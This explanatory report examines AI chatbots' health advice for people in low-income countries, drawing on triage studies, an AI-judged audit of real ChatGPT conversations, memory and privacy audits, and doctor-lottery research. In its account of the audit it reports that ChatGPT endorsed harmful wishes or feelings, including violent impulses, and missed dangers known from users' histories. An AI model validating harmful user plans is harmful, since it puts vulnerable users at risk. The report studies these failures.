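The free-text replies were often better than their scores suggested. Every reply marked as underrating the urgency had told the patient to see a doctor soon, usually the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the typical reply was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to take. Software that reduced each reply to one letter marked this as a failure. A doctor who read a sample of 23 replies rated 20 as safe and didn't agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

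This is a strong objection to the headline number but a weaker defence of ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test because OpenAI doesn't offer it in their region. People can follow advice to be seen today, or at once if a reading is high, only if they have a meter and somebody is there to see them. A parent two hours from a clinic may still not know from that advice whether to set out before dark.

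Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether recommendations changed when the patient added a relative's or friend's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, the recommendation changed 13% of the time with such a remark and 3% of the time without one. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and the doctors still considered nearly all the changed recommendations acceptable. The effect was small, at least for remarks this short.

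The most disturbing result concerns a patient with thoughts of suicide. When the message contained only the patient's account, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 replies. When the researchers added normal blood test results, it showed the banner in none. Unlike the disputed asthma rating, this result doesn't depend on how anyone scored the replies.

### Newer models, and what the older results no longer show

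The newest models in any of these tests are ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how they answered patients' questions about breathing problems, with 150 replies from each. Advice on urgency was right or acceptable in 89% of ChatGPT-5.5's replies, 82% of Gemini's and 75% of Grok's. In 50 replies from each model to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the problem four times, Gemini eight times and Grok eleven times. These results suggest progress on the kind of illness that ChatGPT Health handled badly, though the questions were different. The choice of chatbot also matters, and most people will use whichever one is free and already on their phone.

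Newer models don't always judge urgency better. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (April 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 mental health cases. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each caught all 28 emergencies but got under half the cases right overall, and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as GPT-4o (43% against 42%). They tended to rate the less urgent cases as more urgent than they were. An unnecessary hospital trip that wastes an afternoon in a rich city can cost a family in a poor village several days' earnings, and parents who have made one such trip may ignore the next warning.

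The child in this report's opening example has a fever, a common complaint in Nigerian clinics. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tests models on 200 written cases of fever with no obvious cause, set in Nigerian primary care. Claude Sonnet chose the right urgency in 67.5% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 59.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 39%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that is cheap to run, and a charity or phone company that wants to offer a free service to millions of people will be tempted to use a model like it. The test prompts also included World Health Organization guidance, which no parent would type in.

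Given these newer results, the GPT-3.5 consultations are useful mainly as a starting point, since they no longer show how often a chatbot misses tuberculosis or recommends harmful medicines. The Oxford scores for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ likewise no longer show how well a chatbot does with a complete description. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had phased out the model used in that trial and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, which is very likely true.

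But the spokesperson's answer is about the model, and more than half of the loss in the Oxford trial came after the model had made a useful suggestion. People in late 2026 still decide what to type and which part of the reply to act on. Newer models may have narrowed the gap by asking more questions. Of the free replies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected from the early-2026 models, 37% asked the patient at least one direct question, and 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. Each test stopped after one reply, so it is unknown whether patients would have answered.

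A large Chinese trial could help settle this. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology asked 6,360 people to judge a written case on their own and then again after using either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations. This design separates what people already knew from what the tool added, which the Oxford trial couldn't do. The trial finished in July 2025, but its registration, last updated that November, includes no results.

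### A chatbot designed with its users

If much of the trouble lies in the conversation, one remedy is to design the chatbot around it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, did this in China with P&P Care, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Patients, relatives and health workers helped plan it. Engineers played elderly patients who struggled to describe their symptoms, while residents took the designers' role and criticised the prototypes.

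*Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* quotes an older woman at one workshop who was less afraid that the AI would be wrong than of not knowing how to begin: "I don't want to say the wrong thing." The team responded with videos of 30 seconds or less on how to start, steer and finish a consultation. They also built the chatbot to ask about symptoms, history and living conditions before suggesting a diagnosis, which addresses the problem of incomplete opening messages in the Oxford trial.

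The trial randomly assigned residents of 11 provinces to consult the chatbot either with or without having the lessons first. It analysed 2,113 people, 59% of them rural. The main outcome was health awareness, meaning how well people understood their own health needs. Assessors judged this from the transcripts. The group with lessons scored 2.95 out of 5 and the other group 2.34. The trial didn't measure whether anyone's health improved or whether anyone went to a doctor sooner.

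The trial also can't show whether the chatbot is better than the care people would otherwise have had, because everyone used it. Li and colleagues had wanted a usual-care group, but there were too few doctors, and the available ones didn't want researchers recording their work. After the trial, the team collected 110 recorded consultations from clinics and scored them on the same scale. Clinicians scored 2.86 for diagnosis, compared with 4.13 for the chatbot with lessons.

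The comparison is suggestive, but it favours whoever puts the most into words. In 39% of the recorded visits the clinician examined the patient, for instance by listening to the chest, which P&P Care can't do. The clinics' patients, many of them children, also differed from those in the trial. Li and colleagues report that all of the chatbot's thousands of replies were safe and free of invented facts, but that perfect score probably depends as much on how the replies were checked as on how good they were.

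The people without lessons understood less but didn't know it. The two groups rated their own understanding almost equally, at 3.79 and 3.72. Surveys that ask whether a chatbot was helpful will miss this problem. The lessons also helped rural residents less than people in cities. In an early pilot in the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four out of ten people could complete a consultation until engineers adapted the chatbot to weak connections.

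### Adding up the effect of switching

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that asking a chatbot is clearly better than having no advice, and that its answers are "better than what you would get from your second cousin". But some relatives give better advice than others, so the overall effect of switching to chatbots depends on how many people gave up each kind of adviser and how good that adviser was.

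This can go into a formula:

$$E = \sum_i s_i \,(q_c - q_i)$$

Here *i* stands for each alternative that people gave up by switching to a chatbot, such as asking a drug seller or asking nobody. The share of switchers who would have chosen that alternative is *s_i*, and the shares add up to one. The quality of its advice is *q_i*, and the quality of the chatbot's advice is *q_c*. Multiplying each share by the difference *q_c* − *q_i* and adding the results gives *E*, the average effect of switching.

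One way to judge a chatbot's advice to parents of feverish children is to compare how many children get the right care with how many would have got it otherwise. The right care is rest and fluids at home for most children and a timely clinic visit for a few. In an invented example, 60% of children get the right care when their parents ask a chatbot, compared with 40% when they ask a shopkeeper who sells antibiotics for most fevers, 50% when they ask nobody, and 80% when they ask a community health worker who refers those who need a clinic.

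In the first town, health workers are scarce. In the second, most families have one nearby and would have called her.

| What the parent would have done | Chatbot minus alternative | First town: parents | First town: change in children with right care | Second town: parents | Second town: change in children with right care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the antibiotic seller | +20 points | 50 | +10 | 20 | +4 |
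| Asked nobody | +10 points | 40 | +4 | 10 | +1 |
| Asked the health worker | −20 points | 10 | −2 | 70 | −14 |
| All 100 parents | | 100 | +12 | 100 | −9 |

Switching to the same chatbot gets the right care to 12 more children in the first town and nine fewer in the second, although the chatbot outperforms the shopkeeper by the same margin in both. With these numbers, switching does harm if more than about 43% of parents would otherwise have gone to the health worker, assuming the other parents are split evenly between asking the shopkeeper and asking nobody.

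The Oxford trial shows why a chatbot has to be judged by the advice ordinary people get from it. Suppose a developer tests the same chatbot on complete written descriptions and finds that it gives the right advice for 80% of children. Using 80% instead of 60% turns the second town's loss of nine into a gain of 11, so the developer would recommend the chatbot to a town where it does harm.

The 43% of right choices in the Oxford trial can't be fairly compared with the 52% of cases that untrained practitioners in West Bengal treated correctly, because the two were scored differently. The Oxford participants had to match one of five options exactly, while the West Bengal practitioners could pass by referring a patient with chest pain, even if they also sold him useless tablets. A fair comparison would give the same cases to shopkeepers and to ordinary people with a chatbot, and mark both by the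 same rule.

A single score can also hide the most serious errors. An unnecessary antibiotic and a missed case of severe malaria both count as one child without the right care. It would be better to calculate at least two scores, one for unnecessary medicines and one for dangerous illnesses that reach a clinic too late. A chatbot that sends every worrying fever to hospital would do well on the second score, but families would have to pay for the journeys.

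The formula also assumes that the chatbot serves everybody equally well, which is doubtful. Parents who would otherwise have asked nobody may have the least schooling and the weakest internet connections, and may speak a language that chatbots handle badly. If only 45% of their children got the right care with the chatbot, instead of 60%, those children would do slightly worse than with no advice, and the first town's gain would fall from 12 children to six.

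## What the adviser knows about the person asking

Someone in India asked ChatGPT how to tone their muscles, and it recommended heavy lifting and core exercises. The person had mentioned in an earlier conversation that they had once had surgery on their small intestine. Heavy lifting can reopen the muscle along an old surgical scar and cause a hernia, while for most people the worst likely result of this advice is a strain.

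An average score for a chatbot's advice, such as the one in the previous section's formula, hides cases like this. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) describes the case in a study published in October, which estimates how often advice that looks safe is unsafe for the person who asked.

### How an AI judge scored real conversations

The study reuses the ChatGPT histories that the same two researchers had paid online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload. They identified 15,555 conversations about health from 754 people. Depending on the country, 28% to 49% of these conversations were requests for general health information. About a third concerned symptoms, test results, medicines or a particular illness.

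A doctor couldn't easily read 15,555 conversations, so an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the replies. The researchers chose a Google model so that an OpenAI model wouldn't be scoring OpenAI's replies. For each reply, Gemini was given up to five earlier exchanges and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how well the reply guarded against it, for example by sending the person to a doctor. It then gave an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), which was supposed to be 1 or 2 if harm was both likely and serious. Each conversation got the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk.

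The judge then scored many of the replies again, this time using a profile of the person asking. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, had drawn up each profile from the person's earlier conversations, listing lasting facts that might affect their health, such as a chronic illness, a habit, a debt or a family conflict. The judge used the profile to assess whether the reply was safe for that particular person. The lifting advice scored 6 without the profile and 1 with it.

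### One in five, and then more

Most of the conversations scored well when judged individually. The median score was 6 in all four countries, and the most common score was 7. Still, about one conversation in five was high-risk, and more than half the people in every country had at least one. Risk depended much more on the topic than on the person's age or sex. Between 40% and 48% of questions about managing a particular illness were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of requests for general information.

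Only people who had already revealed something about themselves could have a profile, so the second scoring covered 5,657 conversations from 427 people. The table gives the share of conversations that the judge rated high-risk.

| Conversations and how the judge scored them | India | Brazil | Nigeria | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15,555, in isolation | 21.5% | 22.3% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| The 5,657 with a profile, in isolation | 29.3% | 26.1% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
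| The same 5,657, with the profile | 44.4% | 42.7% | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The profile raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Adding those points to the one in five would be a mistake, because people with a profile were already asking riskier questions.

Across the four countries, the judge rated 293 of every 1,000 conversations with a profile as high-risk without seeing the profile. Once it saw the profile, it also rated 182 of the other 707 as high-risk. That share, about a quarter, was almost the same in every country. The judge also dropped the high-risk rating for about 26 of the original 293, usually because the profile showed that the danger didn't apply to that person. The total therefore rose to 449.

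Fitness conversations changed the most. Depending on the country, between 28% and 38% of them were high-risk in isolation, and between 55% and 68% were high-risk with the profile. Conversations about emotional troubles also got much worse scores. One person in Brazil asked how to build a closer relationship with a relative, and ChatGPT's kind, sensible suggestions scored 7. The score fell to 1 with the profile, which recorded that this relative had abused the person in childhood.

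### What the dangerous replies got wrong

One of the researchers read 100 health conversations from each country and looked closely at the 128 that the judge had rated high-risk. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to send the person to a professional or played down how serious or urgent the problem was. One reply to a person with chest pain on exertion listed only harmless causes. Another recommended diet and exercise to someone with severe anaemia, who needed a doctor quickly. The share of high-risk conversations with such a failure ranged from 19% in Nigeria to 61% in India.

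The actors' visits to Indian pharmacies showed that human sellers can also fail to refer people. With or without a profile, the judge would also give very low marks for safeguards to a seller who hands over two medicines without asking a question. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella didn't score any human advisers, so their results can't show whether these people would have done better at a shop.

Some people asked about someone else's health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependent, such as a child, compared with 1% of men's. The shares for women and men were 9% and 4% in Pakistan, 6% and 1% in Brazil, and 3% for both in India. These questions came mostly from people aged 26 to 35. In one case, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease, contrary to medical guidelines.

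### Newer models did not do better

The histories cover three years of ChatGPT models, and 14,420 of the health conversations used only one main model. In all four countries, the share of these that the judge rated high-risk, based on each conversation alone, rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

| Model | India | Brazil | Nigeria | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 22.2% |
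| GPT-5.1 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.8% | 29.7% | 10.0% | 23.7% |

The researchers count GPT-5.2's figure as a fall only in India and Nigeria, though it is below GPT-5.1's in every country. GPT-5.2's figures are the least reliable because they are based on 30 to 282 conversations per country. Smaller models did worse than their full-sized versions. GPT-5-mini's high-risk share was 30% to 41%, compared with 19% to 24% for GPT-5. This matters for poorer users, who are probably more likely to get the cheaper models.

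The rise is surprising, because newer models usually do better on written medical cases. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of question and the country, which is some evidence against the explanation that people brought harder questions to ChatGPT as they came to trust it. It also appeared among 240 people who had used both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, whose share of high-risk conversations rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. The researchers suggest that newer models refuse less and keep people talking for longer. Longer conversations would be scored as high-risk more often even if each reply were as safe as before, because a conversation takes the score of its worst reply.

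Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk didn't decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, and the evidence supports little more than that. Their data end before the current models. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users, had become better at recognising when someone needs urgent care and at asking for missing details. OpenAI measured this on cases written with doctors, so the results don't show whether real conversations have also become safer.

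### How far to trust the judge

The participants were paid online workers, so the results can't be used to estimate rates for whole countries. The study also leaves out people who can't read or who share a phone, and a local adviser probably matters most to them.

The researchers also never learned what happened to the people who asked for advice. A high-risk score means that an AI model thought harm was likely or serious, and the person may have ignored the advice. One researcher found a specific fault in each of the 128 high-risk conversations, which gives the scores some support, but no doctor graded the conversations. AI judges can be stricter than doctors, as software was in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study of emergencies.

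The instructions for the second scoring also made the judge more likely to find danger, because they told it to look for anything in the profile that might create extra risk and allowed it to take off a point for very vulnerable people. The researchers reply that the marks for likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse, although the scales for these were the same both times. This only partly answers the objection, because the judge had already read the profile when it gave those marks. It is also hard to believe that more than half the fitness advice these people received was really unsafe for them.

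Some profiles may also be wrong, because GPT-5-mini had instructions to treat everything in a conversation as describing one user. A son's asthma could end up in his mother's profile. This would affect a minority of conversations, but they would include many of the questions mothers ask.

Even so, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about three to one in every country, and cases such as the hernia and the abusive relative don't depend on fine judgements about scores. The exact size of the rise, 13 to 17 points, is much less certain than its direction.

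### What a neighbour knows without asking

When a pregnant woman asks about a headache, an ASHA may already know that the woman's husband has lost his job, that the hospital is two buses away, that she and her mother-in-law aren't speaking, and that her last baby came early. A chatbot has only what the woman types, and she may well not think the quarrel or the bus fare is relevant. GiveDirectly's chatbot in Rwanda also lacked information about the villages themselves.

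It is less clear how much drug sellers know about the people they advise. They may know their regular customers well, but in the Nigerian shops they discussed the illness with fewer than half of them. Research with actors can't measure how well sellers know their regulars, because the actors are strangers to them.

Neighbours also know less about a person than they think. The person in Brazil had told ChatGPT about the abuse, which many people would never mention to a health worker who knows the relative. A chatbot may therefore have information about a person that nobody in the village has.

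### The test in Rajasthan

The telephone test by Sehgal and colleagues is one of the few to show what local advisers do with the details of someone's life. The 20 ASHAs came from 12 villages and had an average of 13 years' experience.

In one of the two scripts, the caller had four daughters and a family that wanted a son. She told one ASHA that the girls would marry and leave, and asked who would support her in old age. The ASHA answered that the girls were "the boys now" and that another pregnancy was risky. The caller agreed about the risk but explained that her husband and mother-in-law also wanted a boy. The ASHA repeated both arguments and never discussed the caller's actual worry about money and care in later life.

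Another ASHA did address a practical worry, but she guessed at the answer. The caller asked who would look after the house while she recovered from sterilisation. The ASHA replied, "Your eldest daughter will do a little, right?", and added that the in-laws would help too, though she had no idea whether they would. A third caller asked for help persuading her husband and mother-in-law. The ASHA promised several times to explain things to them, without saying how or when, and then asked if there was any other problem.

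Fifteen of the 20 calls left the caller to sort things out at home, while the other five closed with a next step, an offer of support or an invitation to ring again. In most calls, the ASHA never asked what the caller herself wanted. Four ASHAs gave most of the better responses, and those with more years in the job didn't give them more often.

The callers were strangers, though, and the second ASHA might have known whether a real neighbour's in-laws would help. In an interview, another ASHA said she brings a woman, her husband and her mother-in-law together to talk, and also keeps a private telephone line open for the woman, who may not speak freely in front of them. But people describe their own work favourably, and some of the ASHAs seemed to think the researchers were assessing them for the government.

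In the calls, most of these ASHAs asked few questions when they lacked information. That matters outside the experiment too, because even a neighbour doesn't know everything. People who usually already know the family may get little practice at asking.

Knowing a family can also lead an adviser to take its side. One ASHA said that if the husband agrees, "the whole family becomes easy to work with". This is probably true, so she may spend her effort persuading him instead of finding out what his wife wants. An adviser who had never met the husband could not win the family over through him.

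Two of the 20 proposed playing the practice chatbot's voice to relatives who wouldn't agree. One said she would take the phone along and the recording would "make them understand". Only two women suggested this, but it shows that some local advisers see their difficulty as a lack of authority, even though they already have knowledge of the household that the chatbot lacks.

ASHAs and chatbots seem to fail in opposite ways when people describe their lives. The ASHAs often contradicted callers' worries. In 21 of the 128 high-risk conversations, ChatGPT endorsed something harmful that the user wanted or felt, including one person's violent impulses. A woman who wants support for a bad plan is more likely to get it from the chatbot than from an ASHA.

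### Whether memory closes the gap

Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to carry facts from one conversation into the next. At first it mainly kept a list of saved notes. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer system that summarizes many past conversations in the background, and users can read and correct the summary. OpenAI planned to extend the system to free users within weeks. If it works, people won't have to mention an old operation every time they ask about exercise.

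But a stored fact may not affect the advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella write that in the dangerous cases they examined, the information needed to avoid harm was usually already in the person's history. ChatGPT used it to adapt the tone and content of its replies, but added no warnings or referrals. The announcement of the new system also emphasizes adapting replies to the person. Its examples are about camera equipment, vegetarian meals and a trip to Singapore, and its tests measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passing of time, but not whether it warns a person with a surgical scar about lifting.

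Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) devised the scoring scale that the larger study used. In *Safe for Whom?*, they tested what happens when people volunteer more about themselves. They asked health and finance professionals to invent clients who were more or less vulnerable, for instance because of illness, debt or isolation. The researchers then put common questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another AI model judge the answers. When the judge knew nothing about the client, it rated the answers as safe, at about 5 out of 7. Once it knew the client's circumstances, its score for answers to the most vulnerable clients fell to about 3.

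The researchers next added as many as five facts about the client to each question. The score for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave when it knew nothing about them. Adding the facts that professionals considered most important helped about as much as adding those that ordinary users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. People seem to know what matters when asked to rank it, but the Oxford trial showed that they may still leave it out of their questions. Kempermann and colleagues used invented clients and didn't check their AI judge against experts, but their result agrees with the study of real conversations.

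A chatbot's memory is most useful to someone who regularly uses the same chatbot for their own health. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients to keep diaries for four weeks and found that they used chatbots throughout an illness to decide what to do, prepare to talk to clinicians, make sense of medical terms and find comfort. A chatbot that keeps notes could give such a person some of the continuity that a family doctor provides. It would offer much less to a mother who asks one question a year, about a different child each time. She also has to start the conversation, whereas an ASHA makes home visits.

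Linking medical records to a chatbot could fill some of the gaps, but mostly for people who already have good records. OpenAI launched this feature for adults in the United States, who can link records from American hospitals and data from Apple's health app. Patients of a village practitioner who writes nothing down have no records to link.

### What it costs in privacy

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 users from the same pool of online workers and found health details in 41% of them. To find out whether users had asked ChatGPT to save the notes, the researchers searched the message before each one for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. Fewer than 5% of the notes followed such a request, and ChatGPT had saved the rest by itself.

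The 41% is less alarming than it sounds, because most of these notes contained a person's age, sex or occupation, which the researchers counted when people had given them alongside a health question. Notes about symptoms or stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or HIV, made up under 4% of the total, but they could do real harm. A temporary complaint could also be recorded as a lasting one, as in a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", which might mislead both the chatbot and anyone who reads it months later.

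*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an earlier audit of ChatGPT's memory, found health information saved for 35% of its participants. OpenAI's documentation at the time indicated that the system wouldn't remember sensitive details unless the user asked it to. Both audits cover the older saved notes, which OpenAI has since replaced as the default. Zaman and Hoque say the data users can now export no longer appear to include such notes. This makes it harder for outsiders to check the new system.

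Companies can also change how they use the information. In January 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*, health conversations had a separate space and OpenAI didn't use them to train its main models. Over 70% of the health conversations of people with access took place outside that space, so in July OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It promised then that conversations using those records would not train its models, whatever the user's settings. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, says that OpenAI may now use such conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. It still doesn't use the connected records themselves for this, and users can delete conversations and memories.

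Local advisers aren't always discreet either, which is why many people in the Nigerian slums hid their illnesses from neighbours. The damage from a neighbour's gossip is usually local, but OpenAI's notice allows it to disclose information when the law requires it, and a written history is much more complete than a neighbour's memory. For many women the most immediate risk may be at home. Zaman and Hoque mention shared family devices, and a husband who borrows the phone could find his wife's questions about contraception or get a reply that draws on them.

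The two studies of these online workers lead to conflicting recommendations. Zaman and Hoque want users to be able to stop ChatGPT from remembering health matters while letting it remember things like writing style. For the person with the surgical scar, that would remove the fact that could have prevented the dangerous advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella want safety checks that use the person's history, and they accept that this means keeping more of it. They suggest profiles that stay on the person's device, expire, or remain under the person's control.

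A chatbot could avoid some of the conflict between privacy and good advice by asking for details when they matter, because it wouldn't need to store the answers. It could ask whether someone has ever had an operation before suggesting a lifting programme, whether a patient is pregnant before discussing a dose, or how old a child is before discussing a cough. This would also work for a mother asking about her baby, whose details may not be in her history. It wouldn't work for facts that people don't know or don't want to type, and a list of twenty questions would drive many of them away. For a long-term illness with several medicines, a stored record that the patient has agreed to and can correct is probably worth the loss of privacy.

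## What a knowledgeable relative adds

A daughter who is a doctor remembers her father's last operation, charges him nothing, has no medicines to sell and will probably still be there to advise him in ten years. Researchers have never measured how free, trusted and lasting advice from a machine affects families, so doctors' families are the closest comparison.

Doctors' families are healthier than other families, but doctors also tend to come from educated families, who live longer anyway. For a fair comparison, researchers need similar families, only some of which include a doctor. Medical schools in the Netherlands and Sweden made this comparison possible when they allocated places by lottery.

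### How the lottery makes the comparison fair

For decades, more Dutch school-leavers wanted to study medicine than there were places, and until 1999 a national lottery decided who got in. Good exam grades improved an applicant's odds, but among applicants with similar grades in the same year, winning was luck, so the winners' parents should be much like the losers' parents. Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw confirmed this in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?* (2019), then followed the parents of about 22,000 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999. They left out applicants who already had a doctor for a parent.

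Losers could apply again the next year, and many did. In the end 81% of the winners became doctors, but so did 42% of the losers. Simply comparing the two groups of parents would understate what a doctor adds, because many of the losers' parents have one too. The researchers correct for this with a division:

$$\text{effect of a doctor child} = \frac{\text{difference between winners' and losers' parents}}{\text{difference in the share who became doctors}}$$

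After adjustment for grades and year, winning the first lottery raised the chance of becoming a doctor by 36 percentage points. If the winners' fathers were one point less likely to have died than the losers' fathers, the estimated effect of having a doctor child would be 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8 points. The division also magnifies chance differences, so the estimate is fairly imprecise even with 22,000 families.

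### What the Dutch and Swedish studies found

By the end of 2018, 17% of the Dutch applicants' fathers and 9% of their mothers had died. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of doctors' parents and other parents who had died. A minus sign means that a smaller share of the doctors' parents had died.

| Whom Artmann and colleagues compared with doctors' parents | Fathers | Mothers |
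|---|---|---|
| All other parents | −6.6 | −4.3 |
| Parents of other graduates | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Parents of other applicants to medical school | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Similar parents, using the lottery | 0.0 | +0.7 |

The advantage shrinks as the families being compared become more alike, and it disappears in the lottery comparison. Doctors' parents also cost the health system about as much as other parents. Doctors' fathers were 2 percentage points less likely to see a family doctor in a given year, but the study tested so many outcomes that this could easily be chance. In the online appendix to the published paper, parents who lived within 40 kilometres of their child did no better than those who lived further away. The final version, *Do doctors improve the health care of their parents?* (2022), still concludes that informal access to medical expertise isn't an important cause of differences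 in health care use or deaths.

Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova found much more hopeful results in Sweden, in a study in the same journal issue. Between 2002 and 2010, so many Swedish applicants had top grades that medical schools chose among them by lottery. According to NBER's *If There's a Doctor in the Family, Health Outcomes Improve* (2019), a summary of the working paper, the winners' older relatives were less likely to have a heart attack or heart failure within eight years, and more likely to take medicines that prevent heart attacks. Younger relatives were more likely to get vaccinated.

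To measure longer-term effects, the Swedish team compared doctors' relatives with the relatives of law graduates. After 25 years, having a doctor in the family had cut relatives' mortality by 10%. The benefits were larger for immediate family and for relatives who lived nearby. The team attributed the gains to healthier habits and found no sign that doctors' relatives got faster or better treatment. It estimated that wider access to this kind of expertise could close up to 18% of the health gap between rich and poor.

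### Why one study found gains and the other didn't

The small size of the Swedish lottery is probably a large part of the answer. It had 188 winners and 555 losers, and the team included grandparents, cousins and in-laws to raise the numbers. Kaestner (2022), in *What Did We Learn?*, a comment on both papers, calculates that the Swedish study could reliably detect an effect on heart attacks only if a doctor in the family changed the rate by 88%. For lung cancer the figure is 367%, so the study could not have reliably detected an effect even if the new doctors had prevented every case in their families. When a study this small does find a clear effect, the estimate is usually too big, because an effect of a realistic size wouldn't have stood out.

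Kaestner thinks the Dutch study is too small as well, though far less so. It could reliably detect only changes of at least 18% in fathers' deaths and 25% in mothers'. It could therefore miss a real fall of 10%, the Swedish long-run figure. The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because the Dutch lottery makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves room for a small one.

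The Swedish long-run figure also depends on lawyers' families being a good match for doctors' families. The Swedish team found that the two groups had mostly similar health trends before the children went to university, which is some reassurance. But when Artmann and colleagues made the same comparison with Dutch data, fathers of doctors had lower mortality than fathers of lawyers from the time the children began studying, and they found no such benefit using the lottery. First-year students are unlikely to have prevented many deaths in their families, so doctors' families probably differ from lawyers' families in other ways that affect health.

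The two teams also studied different relatives. The Dutch parents were mostly between 65 and 80 when the researchers observed their health, and a medical student may do more for a teenage cousin who hasn't had her vaccinations than for a 70-year-old father with settled habits. Even so, Dutch parents with a doctor child were no more likely than others to take cholesterol-lowering or blood-thinning medicines, which encouragement from a child should affect.

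Health insurance can't explain the disagreement, because both countries cover everybody. But universal coverage does limit how far either result applies elsewhere. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Doctors and the health care of their parents* (2022), an economist's blog post on the Dutch study, suggests that a doctor in the family would matter much more in a typical developing country. That is very likely right. A Dutch father without a doctor child sees a competent family doctor for free. Someone in Patna with a cough may see a pharmacist who sells him two medicines and never mentions a test. A niece who told him to get his sputum tested could change what happens to him.

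### Knowledge apart from affection

The lotteries decided whether a family had a doctor, but the Dutch applicants who never became doctors presumably still rang their parents, noticed when they looked ill and drove them to appointments. They were well educated, and about a third of those who took another degree studied pharmacy, biomedical science or something else connected with health. The Dutch study therefore shows that full medical training adds little to the help of an attentive, educated child in a country with good family doctors, but it doesn't measure how much that help itself benefits the parents.

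This matters for chatbots because they add knowledge to a family without adding a person. The lottery suggests that extra knowledge will change little for a Dutch pensioner with a good doctor and a sensible daughter, but it does not suggest the same for someone who has neither.

The Swedish team attributes the gains it found as much to the person giving advice as to that person's knowledge. Stanford, where the three economists worked, mentions frequent nagging about medicines, vaccinations and smoking in pregnancy. The researchers didn't observe what families said to each other, so this explanation is a reasonable guess.

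### Doctors' families follow guidelines less

In Sweden, doctors' families are slightly worse than other people at following medical advice, which suggests that nagging by a well-informed relative is not the main benefit of having one. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) uses records of nearly 5.9 million people to measure how often patients and those who treated them followed 63 official guidelines on prescription drugs. For example, one guideline recommends that people take a statin, which lowers cholesterol, after a heart attack, and another recommends that doctors start with a narrow-spectrum antibiotic, which kills fewer kinds of bacteria, when a child has a chest or throat infection.

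The researchers counted people as having access to expertise if they, their partner, a parent or a child were a doctor. Patients without access followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar patients with access. A good part of this gap comes from doctors not following the guidelines when they are the patients. The gap shrinks to 1.8 percentage points when patients who are doctors are excluded, and to 0.9 points when they are included but nurses and pharmacists also count as experts.

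This comparison doesn't use a lottery, so unmeasured differences between families could matter. Finkelstein and colleagues adjusted for income and education, and richer people generally follow guidelines more, which makes it harder to attribute the lower adherence of doctors' families to their income. They also checked whether doctors' families like taking medicines. If so, these families would be worse at following guidelines to avoid a drug and better at following guidelines to take one, but they were about equally bad at both.

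The gap was widest for antibiotics, at 5.2 points. Antibiotic guidelines exist largely to slow the spread of drug resistance, which protects everyone, but parents want whatever will cure their child fastest. In pregnancy, the gap was about twice as wide for drugs that women should use only when clearly needed as for drugs they should avoid altogether. Finkelstein and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise gives people the information, or the confidence, to set aside guidelines they don't think serve them.

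They leave open whether this harms anyone. Some of these families may be right, since a guideline is a rule of thumb and their own doctor may know why it doesn't fit. Others may be overconfident. Either way, the result counts against the idea that people ignore medical advice mainly because they don't understand it. A chatbot that explains guidelines well shouldn't be expected to make people follow them. In *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), patients in China who were given a chatbot before a hospital visit said they were less inclined to do as the doctor advised.

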